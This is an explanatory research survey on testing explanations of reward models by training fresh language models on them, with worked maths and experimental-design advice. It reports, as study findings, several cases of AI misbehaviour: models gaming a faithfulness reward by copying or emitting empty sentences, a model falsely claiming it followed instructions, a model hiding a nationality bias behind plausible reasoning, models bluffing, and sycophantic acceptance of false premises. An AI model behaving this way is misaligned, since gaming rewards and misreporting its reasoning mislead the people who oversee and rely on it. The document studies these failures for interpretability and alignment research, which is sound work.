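# Retraining from an explanation as a test of whether it captures what training taught

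## What the test asks and what it needs

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, an external training signal rates the model's answers, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The signal can come from a network that scores answers, human choices between answers, a program that checks them, or a second model acting as teacher. Often even the people who built the signal don't know exactly what it rewards, so researchers try to write an explanation of it. Retraining from an explanation is a way to check whether that explanation is right. The tester trains a new model on the explanation alone and checks whether it behaves like the model that the original signal produced.

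In a case from OpenAI, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model, a network that scores answers, which had learned from the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The paper's method, ARGO, searches for written criteria that reproduce the reward model's choices. The criteria it found describe a reward model that favors answers that treat the user's premise as valid and confirm it confidently. Someone might summarize this as "Prefer the answer that accepts the user's premise and sounds confident." That sentence may pick the same answers as the reward model most of the time and still be a poor guide to what the reward model teaches. To find out, a researcher could train a model that has never met the reward model, using only that sentence as a guide, and then ask it questions that rest on false premises.

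### The test in steps

1. Fix a base model, the model as it was before the training signal was applied, and record how often it shows the behavior in question.
2. Train one copy of it on the original signal. The result is the original model. (Often it already exists.)
3. State the explanation in a form that can do the work of a signal, such as a criterion by which another model can score answers.
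4. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the explanation alone, with the same prompts, algorithm and settings. The result is the retrained model.
5. Put the same new prompts to all three models and compare what they do.

Suppose the base model goes along with a false premise in 20 of 100 questions and the original model does so in 65. If the retrained model does so in 62, that is good evidence that the sentence captures what the signal taught. If it does so in only 25, either the sentence left out most of what the signal taught or something went wrong in the run. The base model's figure matters as much as the other two, because if it had been 60, a retrained model's score of 62 would be almost no evidence about the sentence.

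Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *IR³* and called it "forward verification". They reconstructed a reward by comparing the original model's answers with the base model's, then trained a new model from the same base on the reconstruction. They already knew that the reconstruction ranked answers much as the true reward did, but they trained the new model anyway because two rewards can match on average and still differ in the cases that shape training.

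### How a signal trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt. A model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities is called a policy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the signal scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with more prompts.

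The score often comes from a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to build one. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces a single number, and trains it to give the chosen response the higher number. The standard recipe ties scores to choices by this rule:

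P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores mean even odds, and if r₁ is one point higher, people should prefer response 1 about 73% of the time.

A rubric is a set of written criteria for scoring a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. The scores usually come from a judge, a language model that reads the prompt, the response and the criteria. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It includes hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles, such as avoiding needless detail. The sentence about premises and confidence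 is a rubric with a single item, which is why a model can train on it.

Distillation uses a teacher model in place of a score. In the simplest form, the teacher writes responses and the student learns to imitate them. In a finer-grained form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, which was used to train several recent large models, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes.

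### What training on a reward aims at

Reinforcement learning on language models usually carries a penalty for moving away from the base model, since a model that chases the score without restraint tends to find degenerate ways to raise it. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbols are these:

- x is the prompt and y a response to it.
- r(x, y) is the reward, and E[…] its average over responses that π writes.
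- π₀ is the base model.
- KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It averages log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses that π writes, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the model near its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

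The new probability of a response is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all responses to the prompt, so the new probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that no policy other than π\* does as well. In outline, the quantity to maximize equals β·log Z(x) minus β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest only when π equals π\*.

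For example, a prompt might have two possible responses. Response A confidently accepts a false premise, and response B corrects it. The base model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0, and β is 0.5, so exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39 for A and exp(0) is 1 for B. Multiplying each base probability by its exponential gives 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for B. These sum to 2.28, so after training A has a probability of 1.48/2.28, or about 65%.

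Now suppose the explanation mentions only the premise and not the confident tone, so its judge scores A at 0.6 and B at 0. The judge ranks A above B, as the reward model does, so agreement on this pair is perfect. But training on the judge's scores brings A to only 45%, because training depends on the size of the gap between the scores, which agreement doesn't measure.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) includes a lemma that quantifies the effect of such a mismatch. A policy that is optimal for a substitute reward scores lower on the original objective than the policy that is optimal for the true reward, by exactly β times the KL divergence from the first policy to the second. In the example, the shortfall is about 0.04, against a best possible value of 0.41. The divergence between the two trained models is therefore a measure of how much the explanation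 got wrong.

The formula also limits what anyone can infer about the reward from the trained model. Adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, because Z(x) absorbs it. As Lambert's derivation shows, even a perfectly trained model therefore determines its reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Real training runs determine it less precisely, because they sample a small part of the possible responses and stop short of the optimum. Two rewards can therefore disagree about responses the model never writes, with no visible effect on its behavior. Beigi and colleagues accept this and look for a reward that accounts for the change in behavior, whether or not it is the one the developer used.

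### Three things an explanation may claim

The claim "The reward model favors confident answers that accept the user's premise" can mean three different things, and whoever runs the test should decide which one they are testing.

A scoring claim is only about the signal, such as the claim that the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that accepts the premise than to one that doesn't. Checking it requires a set of answer pairs but no training.

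A teaching claim is a prediction about how training on a signal will change a particular base model, for example that it will accept more premises. What a signal rewards differs from what it teaches more often than one might expect. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes models trained on a reward for answers that stay faithful to their source documents. Qwen3.5-9B raised its reward from 87.1 to 98.9, largely by copying. The copied share of its answers rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, their average length fell from about 74 words to 14, and the rate at which they contained the correct answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same reward, settled on empty sentences such as "A film was made." and reached a reward of 99.8 with almost no correct answers. "This signal rewards faithfulness" is a fair description of the scoring, but it doesn't predict either outcome, and the outcomes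 differed because the base models were different.

Rubric-based rewards can cause the same problem. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one model trained on such a reward ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 for the base model. In 56 of those, it said that it had followed the instructions. It also failed 63% of the instructions about capitalization. Much of the drop in accuracy came from text the model added around its answers. A looser check, which also tries each response without its first line, last line or bold markup, recovered 12 points of accuracy.

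A mechanism claim describes what happens inside the trained model, for example that it has an internal representation of what the user believes and bases its answer on that. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explains why behavior cannot settle such a claim. It studies robot-controlling models that write out their reasoning before they act. Such a model can write reasoning that fits its action at every step but compute the action without using that reasoning.

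A behavioral match between the original and the retrained model is evidence about what training taught, but only weak evidence about what training scored. For example, a reward model might reward length while the explanation says it rewards thoroughness. Both training runs may produce long, detailed answers, so the models would match even though the explanation is wrong about the scoring. A match gives almost no evidence about mechanism, since two networks can reach the same answers by different routes.

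*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly contrasts the usual standard in supervised learning, accuracy on a fixed dataset, with the standard in reinforcement learning, where a simulator is good if policies trained inside it succeed in the real world. Retraining applies the second kind of standard to an explanation, judging it by how a model trained from it behaves.

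### Sufficiency and necessity

The five steps above test whether an explanation is sufficient for a behavior, meaning that training on it alone reproduces the behavior. Testing whether the named part of a signal is necessary takes a separate run, in which the trainer removes that part from the original signal and trains on everything else. The part is necessary if the behavior then fails to appear.

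Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show how the two fit the formula. If the rewarded qualities are statistically independent, the reward splits into a sum with one term per quality, and each term pushes the log-probability of a response up or down separately. Removing a quality then means subtracting its term from the reward. Independence is a strong assumption, since confident answers may also tend to be longer or more specific, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. In the two-response example, let response A earn 0.6 for accepting the premise and 0.4 for its tone:

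| What the model trains on | Score of A | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | 20% |
| The full signal | 1.0 | 65% |
| Premise term only | 0.6 | 45% |
| Tone term only | 0.4 | 36% |

Training on the premise term alone produces a little over half of the change, so an explanation that names only the premise is partly sufficient. Training without that term still raises A from 20% to 36%, so the term is only partly necessary. Real results are likely to be partial like this more often than all-or-nothing. A part of the signal can also be fully sufficient but unnecessary, if another part would have produced the same behavior by itself.

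### What "fresh" can mean

The cleanest choice of fresh model is another copy of the base checkpoint, the saved weights from which the original run started. Beigi and colleagues used one. Both runs then start from π₀, so any difference between their results comes from the signal or from chance.

A fresh model may also belong to another family. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes its training signal from a pair of teacher models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and uses it to train a different student. Success on a new model shows that the signal carries over, but failure is harder to interpret because even a perfect explanation produces a different result when π₀ changes. If a model starts with response A at 2%, the reward from the example raises A to 13%, compared with 65% in the first model. A fair comparison therefore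 also requires measuring the original signal's effect on the second model. That model may be unable to learn some behaviors. Bhalla and colleagues warn that if a model almost never shows a trait before this kind of training, teaching it the trait without damaging its other abilities is almost surely impossible.

In classic reinforcement learning, on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, a "fresh" model usually means one with random weights. The explanation then has to supply everything the original reward supplied, including guidance through early attempts that a trained model would never make. This version of the test is hardly practical for language models, because a network with random weights produces noise, and a judge can't use a sentence about premises and confidence to tell one string of noise from another.

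## Extracting an explanation that a model can be trained on

Once an explanation is written as a sentence, such as "Prefer the answer that accepts the user's premise and sounds confident", it is easy to train a model on it. Researchers have looked for such sentences in the scores of reward models, in people's choices between answers, in the checkpoints of a training run, and in what trained models write about their own decisions. Most checked their explanations only by agreement, meaning how often a judge that follows the explanation prefers the same one of two answers as the original signal. A group at Stanford also trained new models on the explanations it found.

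### Searching for a rubric that reproduces a reward model

With ARGO, Sodhi and colleagues treat the task as a search over rubrics. The judge stays fixed. It is a reasoning model that reads a rubric and compares two responses, and the search looks for the rubric that minimizes

E[KL(P_RM(y₁ beats y₂ | x) ‖ P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | x, rubric))]

P_RM is the reward model's probability that response y₁ is better than y₂ for prompt x, and P_judge is the judge's probability of the same when given the rubric. E is the average over a dataset of response pairs.

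Matching the reward model's probabilities is harder than picking the same winners. Suppose the reward model gives response 1 a 90% chance of being better. A judge that gives it 60% picks the same winner but still receives a penalty of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Under the standard rule for turning scores into preferences, 90% corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points between the two responses' scores, and 60% to only 0.4. Since training depends on the size of this gap, an explanation that gets the probabilities right is a better candidate for retraining than one that only gets the winners right.

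The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its average agreement with the reward model.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. A review of the last round's attempts goes into the next prompt, with notes on what worked and what didn't.

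The reinforcement learning here trains the model that writes rubrics. It doesn't train a chat model to follow them.

Sodhi and colleagues ran the search on the reward model described earlier, which was trained on data from ordinary users (Population A), and on a second one trained on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). A top rubric for Population A ranks relevance and concrete deliverables above accuracy, and gives deliverables high value "even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for Population B puts providing exactly what was requested, with few extras, first and factual and technical accuracy second. It penalizes long menus of options, invented details and claims of impossible actions (such as "email sent"), and it rewards keeping refusals under 60 words. The two groups had seen different prompts and responses, so the rubrics differ because of the data as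 well as the people.

On pairs held out from the search, rubrics fitted to the labels of the Population A reward model reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices, leaving a pattern that is easier for a rubric to capture. A retraining test should fit the explanation to whatever trained the original model. If that was a reward model, the raw human labels are the wrong target and also harder to fit. Even at 76% accuracy, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four, while random guessing would produce disagreement on half.

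The rubrics also changed form during the search. In the first 200 steps for Population B, they relied on gates and caps. For example, an answer that broke a literal format or language requirement could score no more than 4 overall. Between steps 200 and 599, they used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the gates and weights were gone, the judge chose how to combine the criteria, and the rubrics' accuracy was at its highest. This form is good for agreement but complicates retraining, because part of the explanation is now in how the judge combines the criteria. Using the same rubric with a different judge may produce a different training signal.

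ARGO can reveal things a developer would want to know before any training. Applied to a reward model for web page design, it produced rubrics that put most weight on content, layout and typography and less on whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages although its buttons were broken. But Sodhi and colleagues did not train a chat model on any of these rubrics. They propose, as future work, editing a learned rubric, training against a judge that uses the edited version, and measuring whether the targeted behavior changes without new failures.

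### Fitting objectives to a training run

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a method that takes the reward scores and a series of checkpoints from a training run and produces a short list of objectives. Each objective is a phrase, such as "Increase response length and verbosity", that a judge can use to score responses, and a weighted sum of these scores approximates the reward. One run on a reward model for helpfulness gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear practical advice, 0.27 to length, and 0.08 to permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts.

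The search is greedy, adding one objective at a time. For each addition, it draws 100 random prompts and picks the 25 on which the current formula predicts the reward worst. A language model reads how the responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint and proposes candidate objectives. The search keeps the candidate that leaves the smallest error. Suppose the reward model scores a detailed answer about picking locks at 0.9, and a formula that includes only detail predicts 0.6, leaving a residual of 0.3. The search picks prompts with large residuals next, so the language model is more likely to propose an objective that accounts for what detail missed.

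The error measure, Obj-Error, is the square root of the average squared residual over responses from all the checkpoints. To guard against overfitting, Chen and colleagues fit the weights on the earlier checkpoints and measure the error on the last one.

An objective must then pass two checks. First, it must be interpretable, meaning that the scores evaluators assign from its description alone differ from its own scores by at most 0.15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Second, it must follow a predictable trend, meaning that its average score across the checkpoints fits a straight line, a logarithm, a power law or a saturating exponential with a mean squared error of at most 0.12.

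The first of these checks is weaker than its name suggests. Two small language models replace the human evaluators, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, is also the judge that produces the objective's scores. Chen and colleagues collected 400 ratings from people, which correlated with the judge's scores at 0.497, so people and the judge apply the objectives in related but far from identical ways. This is tolerable for retraining, because the judge does the scoring, but someone who reads the phrase may expect a different behavior from the one it trains.

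### What "over 90%" measures

Chen and colleagues did train policies on the discovered objectives, so their headline figure is a retraining result. They report that the method "consistently captures > 90% of reward behavior". The measure behind this is called Model-Fit:

Model-Fit = (average true reward of the model trained on the discovered objectives) / (average true reward of the model trained on the true reward)

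They computed it for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B under two common reinforcement learning algorithms. In some runs the true reward was a known mix of three criteria, which for summaries were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. In others the true reward came from open-source reward models. Obj-Disco was the only method tested that consistently passed 90%. The runs with known criteria are the easier case because a language model judge also supplied the true reward in those runs.

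Model-Fit can overstate how much of the original improvement retraining recovers, because it doesn't subtract the reward the base model already earned. Suppose the base model earns 0.60, the original model 0.80 and the retrained model 0.73. Model-Fit is 0.73/0.80, or 91%, but the retrained model has made only 0.13 of the 0.20 improvement, or 65%. The base model would get 75% with no training at all. The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to every score wouldn't affect training, but it would raise the 91% to 96%. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't show that the retrained model behaves like the original, since different behavior can earn the same reward.

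A study with people tests behavior more directly. Participants saw a response from the original model and chose the most similar of four others. These came from the base model and from models trained on three sets of objectives: those of Obj-Disco, those of a simpler method that filters a batch of proposals, and a list that a language model wrote in one go. Over 480 judgments, participants chose the Obj-Disco model 35.6% of the time, the model trained on the one-go list 27.1%, the base model 20.6% and the filtering method's model 16.7%. Chance is 25%. Obj-Disco clearly did best, though by much less than readers might expect from the "over 90%" figure. None of the four candidates was a second response from the original model, so it's hard to know how often people would have chosen a perfect copy. Participants also chose the model trained on the filtering method's objectives less often than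 the base model, which had no such training.

An explanation can probably have a high Model-Fit and still leave out something important. The one-go list sometimes came close to Obj-Disco on Model-Fit. But when Chen and colleagues ran each method 34 times on the helpfulness reward model, the one-go list never included an objective that their checker flagged as misaligned, while Obj-Disco's list did in 58.8% of runs. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is loose. Still, an objective with a weight of 0.08 may be the one a safety team most needs to find, even though it hardly changes the average reward.

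The runs also produced conflicting objectives. One gave permissiveness about illegal acts as a goal, and another on the same reward model gave "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" with a weight of 0.03. A tester should therefore extract an explanation several times before paying for training, and treat an objective that appears only once as a guess.

Chen and colleagues also tried a repair, replacing an objective about describing illegal activity in more detail with one about reducing harmful advice, and then training again. They applied Obj-Disco to the new model ten times, and none of the runs found a misaligned objective. Given how often the method had found one before, this is good evidence that something changed, though it comes from the method's own output, not from a count of harmful answers.

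### Agreement as a check

Nearly everyone reports agreement because it is easy to measure. But the figure means little unless we also know how well the same judge does without an explanation.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses a set of human choices between pairs of texts into a constitution, a short list of principles in plain language. For each pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a judge use each principle to vote on the pairs. It then keeps the principles that help reproduce the human choices and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

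When GPT-4o picked the better output without a constitution, its choices closely matched ordinary human choices, and adding a constitution didn't improve the match. A high score on those labels is almost no evidence about the constitution, so Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then matched 27% of them without a constitution and 66% with one. With 324 pairs each for extraction and testing, instead of 65, the figures were 34% and 61%. The gain must come from the constitution, because GPT-4o's default choices favored the opposite labels. ARGO's 76% would be easier to interpret alongside a comparable figure for the same judge.

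The results on the reversed labels also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that worked for GPT-4o. A tester who had tried only the weaker judge might have rejected a good explanation.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025) extracts rubrics from just 70 preference pairs. With them, Qwen3-8B scores 80.91% on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 78.20% for a trained reward model of the same size. This is impressive for grading, but it doesn't show that the rubrics explain the reward model, because a faithful explanation would have to reproduce any mistakes the reward model makes.

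Predicting the winner also demands less than identifying what moved the score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test this by editing responses. Their explainer looks at two responses and names behaviors that might account for the reward model's preference. A language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and, separately, removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores the edited versions. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. He and colleagues use the outcomes to train the explainer further, and then test it on 300 new pairs. With Qwen3-4B as the explainer, the results were:

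| Reward model | Predicts the winner | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers the score | Both edits work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 86.2% | 59.4% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 86.8% | 55.8% | 53.3% | 42.9% |

Descriptions that picked the winner about nine times in ten survived both edits less than half the time. Some of these failures must come from the editing, since a language model can't always add confidence to an answer without changing something else. Still, the gap is wide enough that an explanation tested only for agreement looks under-tested. The edits take a few model calls and no retraining, so they are worth doing first. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models against biases they had found, but they did not train a policy on the explanations.

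### What preference data can't show

An explanation drawn from preference data can only include qualities that varied in the data. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people expressed in it. If both answers in every pair accept the user's premise, the labels can't show whether people like answers that do so.

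Their method takes the difference between numerical representations of the two responses. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each difference into a few active features, then finds recurring contrasts. A language model describes each feature in words. A second model labels new pairs from the description alone, and the researchers discard any feature whose activity doesn't correlate reliably with the labels. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people choose a response, with length held constant. On LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, refusing the request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points.

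These explanations used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair. They predicted human choices with an average AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a reward model trained on the same data reached 0.766. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. People's written explanations of their own choices fitted at least one active feature 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

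This leaves a good part of the reward model's behavior unexplained, and a longer list of named qualities may not explain the rest. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) found that 15 named dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between chat responses. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preference. But as they point out, two responses differ in so many ways at once that a choice between them rarely shows which difference mattered.

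Movva and colleagues and Findeis and colleagues both warn that their explanations show what correlates with people's choices, not why people made them. For instance, some constitutions drawn from ordinary human choices included an instruction for the judge to prefer verbose or redundant answers, which is unlikely to be anyone's conscious rule. This matters less for retraining than for psychology because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with the labels. If longer answers won more often, training could teach a model to favor length, whatever the voters had in mind.

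### Asking the trained model

The easiest source of an explanation would be the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what training taught. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B to approve or reject loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, its decisions followed that rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but its written reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and mostly in a recap of the application.

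The model's reasoning was plausible, but it changed with the applicant's nationality. The model described a shortfall of about $1,100 between income and expenses as minor for a Canadian but as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. This reasoning also influenced the recommendations. When the researchers switched the nationality in the application but kept the original reasoning, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Most of the bias therefore passed through reasoning that never mentioned it.

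An explanation based on this reasoning would be something like "Approve applicants whose income covers their expenses." A model trained on that sentence would not learn to sort applicants by nationality, so a retraining test would show that the self-report was wrong, but the tester still would not know the actual rule.

The result is preliminary and concerns one small chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. The model did mention net income, an acceptable reason for a loan decision, when that was the rewarded attribute. The evidence also comes from the reasoning that accompanied each decision, not from asking the model directly what training had taught it. Self-reports are best used as a source of hypotheses, which need the same checks as any others.

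### Making the explanation trainable

An explanation that passes these checks may still be unusable as a training signal. For example, "The reward model favors confidence" doesn't specify how a judge should score a confident answer that is wrong, or whether confidence counts in a poem. Before the training run, the tester has to turn the explanation into a method for scoring any response the new model might write.

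The first step is to settle the explanation's scope, because if the training prompts go beyond the cases that produced it, the judge will have to decide without its guidance. RewardExplainer's descriptions each concern one pair of responses, and He and colleagues had to cluster them to draw general conclusions about a reward model. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their findings don't cover those. ARGO learns one rubric per domain, which Sodhi and colleagues admit can be too coarse when the same rubric covers both sales reports and legal documents.

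The next step is to extract the weights and the rule for combining scores. The usual rule is the weighted sum that Shan and Shao give, but a cap or a gate can reverse its effect. For example, a rubric might give accepting the premise a weight of 0.6 and accuracy a weight of 0.4. Response A accepts a false premise, so it scores 1 for acceptance and 0 for accuracy. Response B corrects the premise, so it scores 0 for acceptance and 1 for accuracy. The weighted sum is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but if inaccurate answers are capped at 0.3, A falls below B. If the base model gives A a probability of 20% and β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, training on the plain sum raises that probability to 27%, while training with the cap lowers it to 17%, even though the criteria and weights are the same.

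ARGO's later rubrics leave this combination to the judge. This works only if the tester keeps the judge and its prompt fixed and counts them as part of the explanation. The ARGO judge also compares two responses, whereas many training methods need a score for each response. A tester who switches the judge from comparing to scoring should measure agreement again, because a judge can rank pairs well and still give nearly every response 7 out of 10.

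An explanation should state conflicts between criteria explicitly, because two signals with similar lists of criteria often differ in how they handle those conflicts. Both of ARGO's populations value accuracy and directness, but they differ when an answer can't have both. A judge learns more about Population A from the remark about minor inaccuracies than from the names of the eight categories.

Finally, the explanation should contain no examples copied from the original training data or the original model's responses. A judge that sees such examples can reward responses for resembling them, so the retrained model may behave like the original for reasons that aren't in the stated criteria. Chen and colleagues do give their judge sample responses of low, medium and high quality, but a language model writes new ones for each objective. Copying can be subtle. For example, one line in the Population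 B rubric is about users who ask for "extreme examples", which reads like a note on a single conversation. Before training, a tester should rewrite such a line as a general rule or remove it, and then check how much agreement falls.

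## Setting up the retraining run and its controls

Once a judge can apply the explanation to any response, the tester can plan the training run. A retrained model may come to resemble the original for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The judge might favor the behavior whatever its instructions, or almost any further training might bring it out. Much of the planning therefore goes into extra runs that would reveal such causes. The work goes in this order:

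1. Freeze the explanation, along with the judge, its prompt and the rule for combining scores.
2. Choose the base model, training algorithm, prompts and run length, and keep them the same in every run.
3. Write down which behaviors to measure, on which prompts, and what result would count as a pass.
4. Train the arms. An arm is a group of runs that share a training signal and differ only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the prompts and the random choices in sampling.
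5. Compare the arms on held-out prompts, which resemble the training prompts but were not among them, and on shifted prompts, which differ in topic or form.

### Freezing the explanation and the plan

Freezing means that nobody edits the explanation after seeing how a model trained on it behaves. Suppose the first retrained model accepts 25 of 100 false premises, the tester adds a line about tone to the explanation, and a second model trained on the new version accepts 62. The new explanation may well be better, but the tester has fitted it to the result, so it needs new runs and test prompts. The judge also has to stay the same. A company that hosts a judge can update it without notice, so it is safer to use a model whose weights the tester can store.

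Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, checked their rubric before using it to train a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and gave their reasons, which the team turned into four weighted criteria. The team then compared the judge's scores with expert grades it had held back and froze the judge before training began, so a mistake found in the comparison would have wasted only a few judge calls.

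The analysis plan should also be fixed before the first run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, which studied what happens when a developer edits a reward model partway through training. They fixed their forecasts and analysis before the first of 54 runs. One rule excluded an arm from the main analysis if more than 10% of its responses hit the length limit. Two of the eight edited reward models triggered the rule, with 48% and 30% of responses at the limit. Readers can accept these exclusions because the team set the rule before seeing any results. For later batches, the team set numerical pass marks and reported the ones it missed.

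In the sycophancy example, the explanation could count as passing if retraining from it recovers at least half of the original change, clearly beats a generic instruction to the same judge, and leaves every other measured behavior within 5 points of the original model's. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but choosing them after the run would be worse.

### What to hold constant

Bansal and colleagues kept the model, the optimizer, the number of sampled responses and the training budget the same, and changed only the reward. A retraining test should also hold constant the prompts, the learning rate, the length limit and β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the base model.

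The scale of the scores is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues mostly used an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so a reward with a wider spread produces larger updates, much like a higher learning rate. Their edited reward models differed in spread by a factor of up to 1.56. A judge that scores from 0 to 1 and a reward model that scores from −5 to 10 could differ far more. One remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a constant, so that they vary as much as the original scores do across the base model's responses to the same prompt. This adds a number that the explanation didn't contain, which seems acceptable because a sentence about premises and confidence doesn't specify a scale.

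GRPO, a widely used algorithm, largely removes the scale problem by computing

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

for each group of responses to a prompt. But if the judge gives all eight responses 7 out of 10, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a pass/fail criterion that 10% of responses meet, the chance that all eight get the same score is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Bansal and colleagues measured this before training by sampling eight rewrites per question from the untrained model. A pass/fail reward gave differing scores in only 6.5% of groups, while a graded reward that included the rubric did so in about 44%. A tester can run the same check on the judge and the original signal. If the judge separates far fewer groups, a weak result may only mean that the retrained model had less to learn from.

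### How long to train

A short run saves money, but it can lead to the opposite conclusion from a long one. Wang and colleagues started from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a reward model for 600 steps. They made copies of the reward model that gave more or less reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, then continued training the model on each copy for 200 steps. Among other things, they tracked rent, the gap between the original reward model's score and the score from two stronger reward models. Rising rent means the model is gaining points without a matching gain in quality.

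Before training, the team forecast how six of the edits would rank by their effect on rent. Over steps 20 to 30 the forecast was nearly right, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking also reversed between step 25 and step 200, so relying on the results of a shorter run would have been no better. The reversal appeared again when the team equalized the spread of the rewards and when they used GRPO.

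Some results did not reverse. At step 200, the team had correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes in formatting and similar features for which its forecast was consistent across starting models. The order also held when the team replaced the artificial edits with three reward models trained on other or larger datasets. An exploratory analysis linked the late rise in rent to how far the model had moved from its starting point, and models moved furthest after edits that cut the reward for headers. Early results are probably more reliable for a behavior that the signal rewards directly than for overall quality.

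A model's behavior can also reverse within a single run. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained models on a logic task where they could bluff for a guaranteed reward or give the honest answer, which was rewarded only if a program accepted the supporting work. In one run, the share of honest answers fell from 89% at step 20 to 6% at step 80, then climbed back to 81% by step 120. The rewards in that run were almost balanced, and runs with a large reward for honesty were much steadier. But a tester doesn't usually know in advance which kind of run they have.

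The retrained model should train for as many steps as the original did, with measurements along the way. If the original run was too long to repeat in full, the tester can rerun the original training for fewer steps and compare the two models at equal step counts. The tester should choose the final checkpoint in advance to avoid picking one where the models happen to agree.

Wang and colleagues' forecast is also a useful check before a retraining run. Adapted to this purpose, it estimates the early gap in a behavior between the retrained and original models:

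gap ≈ κ · E[Cov(f, r_judge − r_original)]

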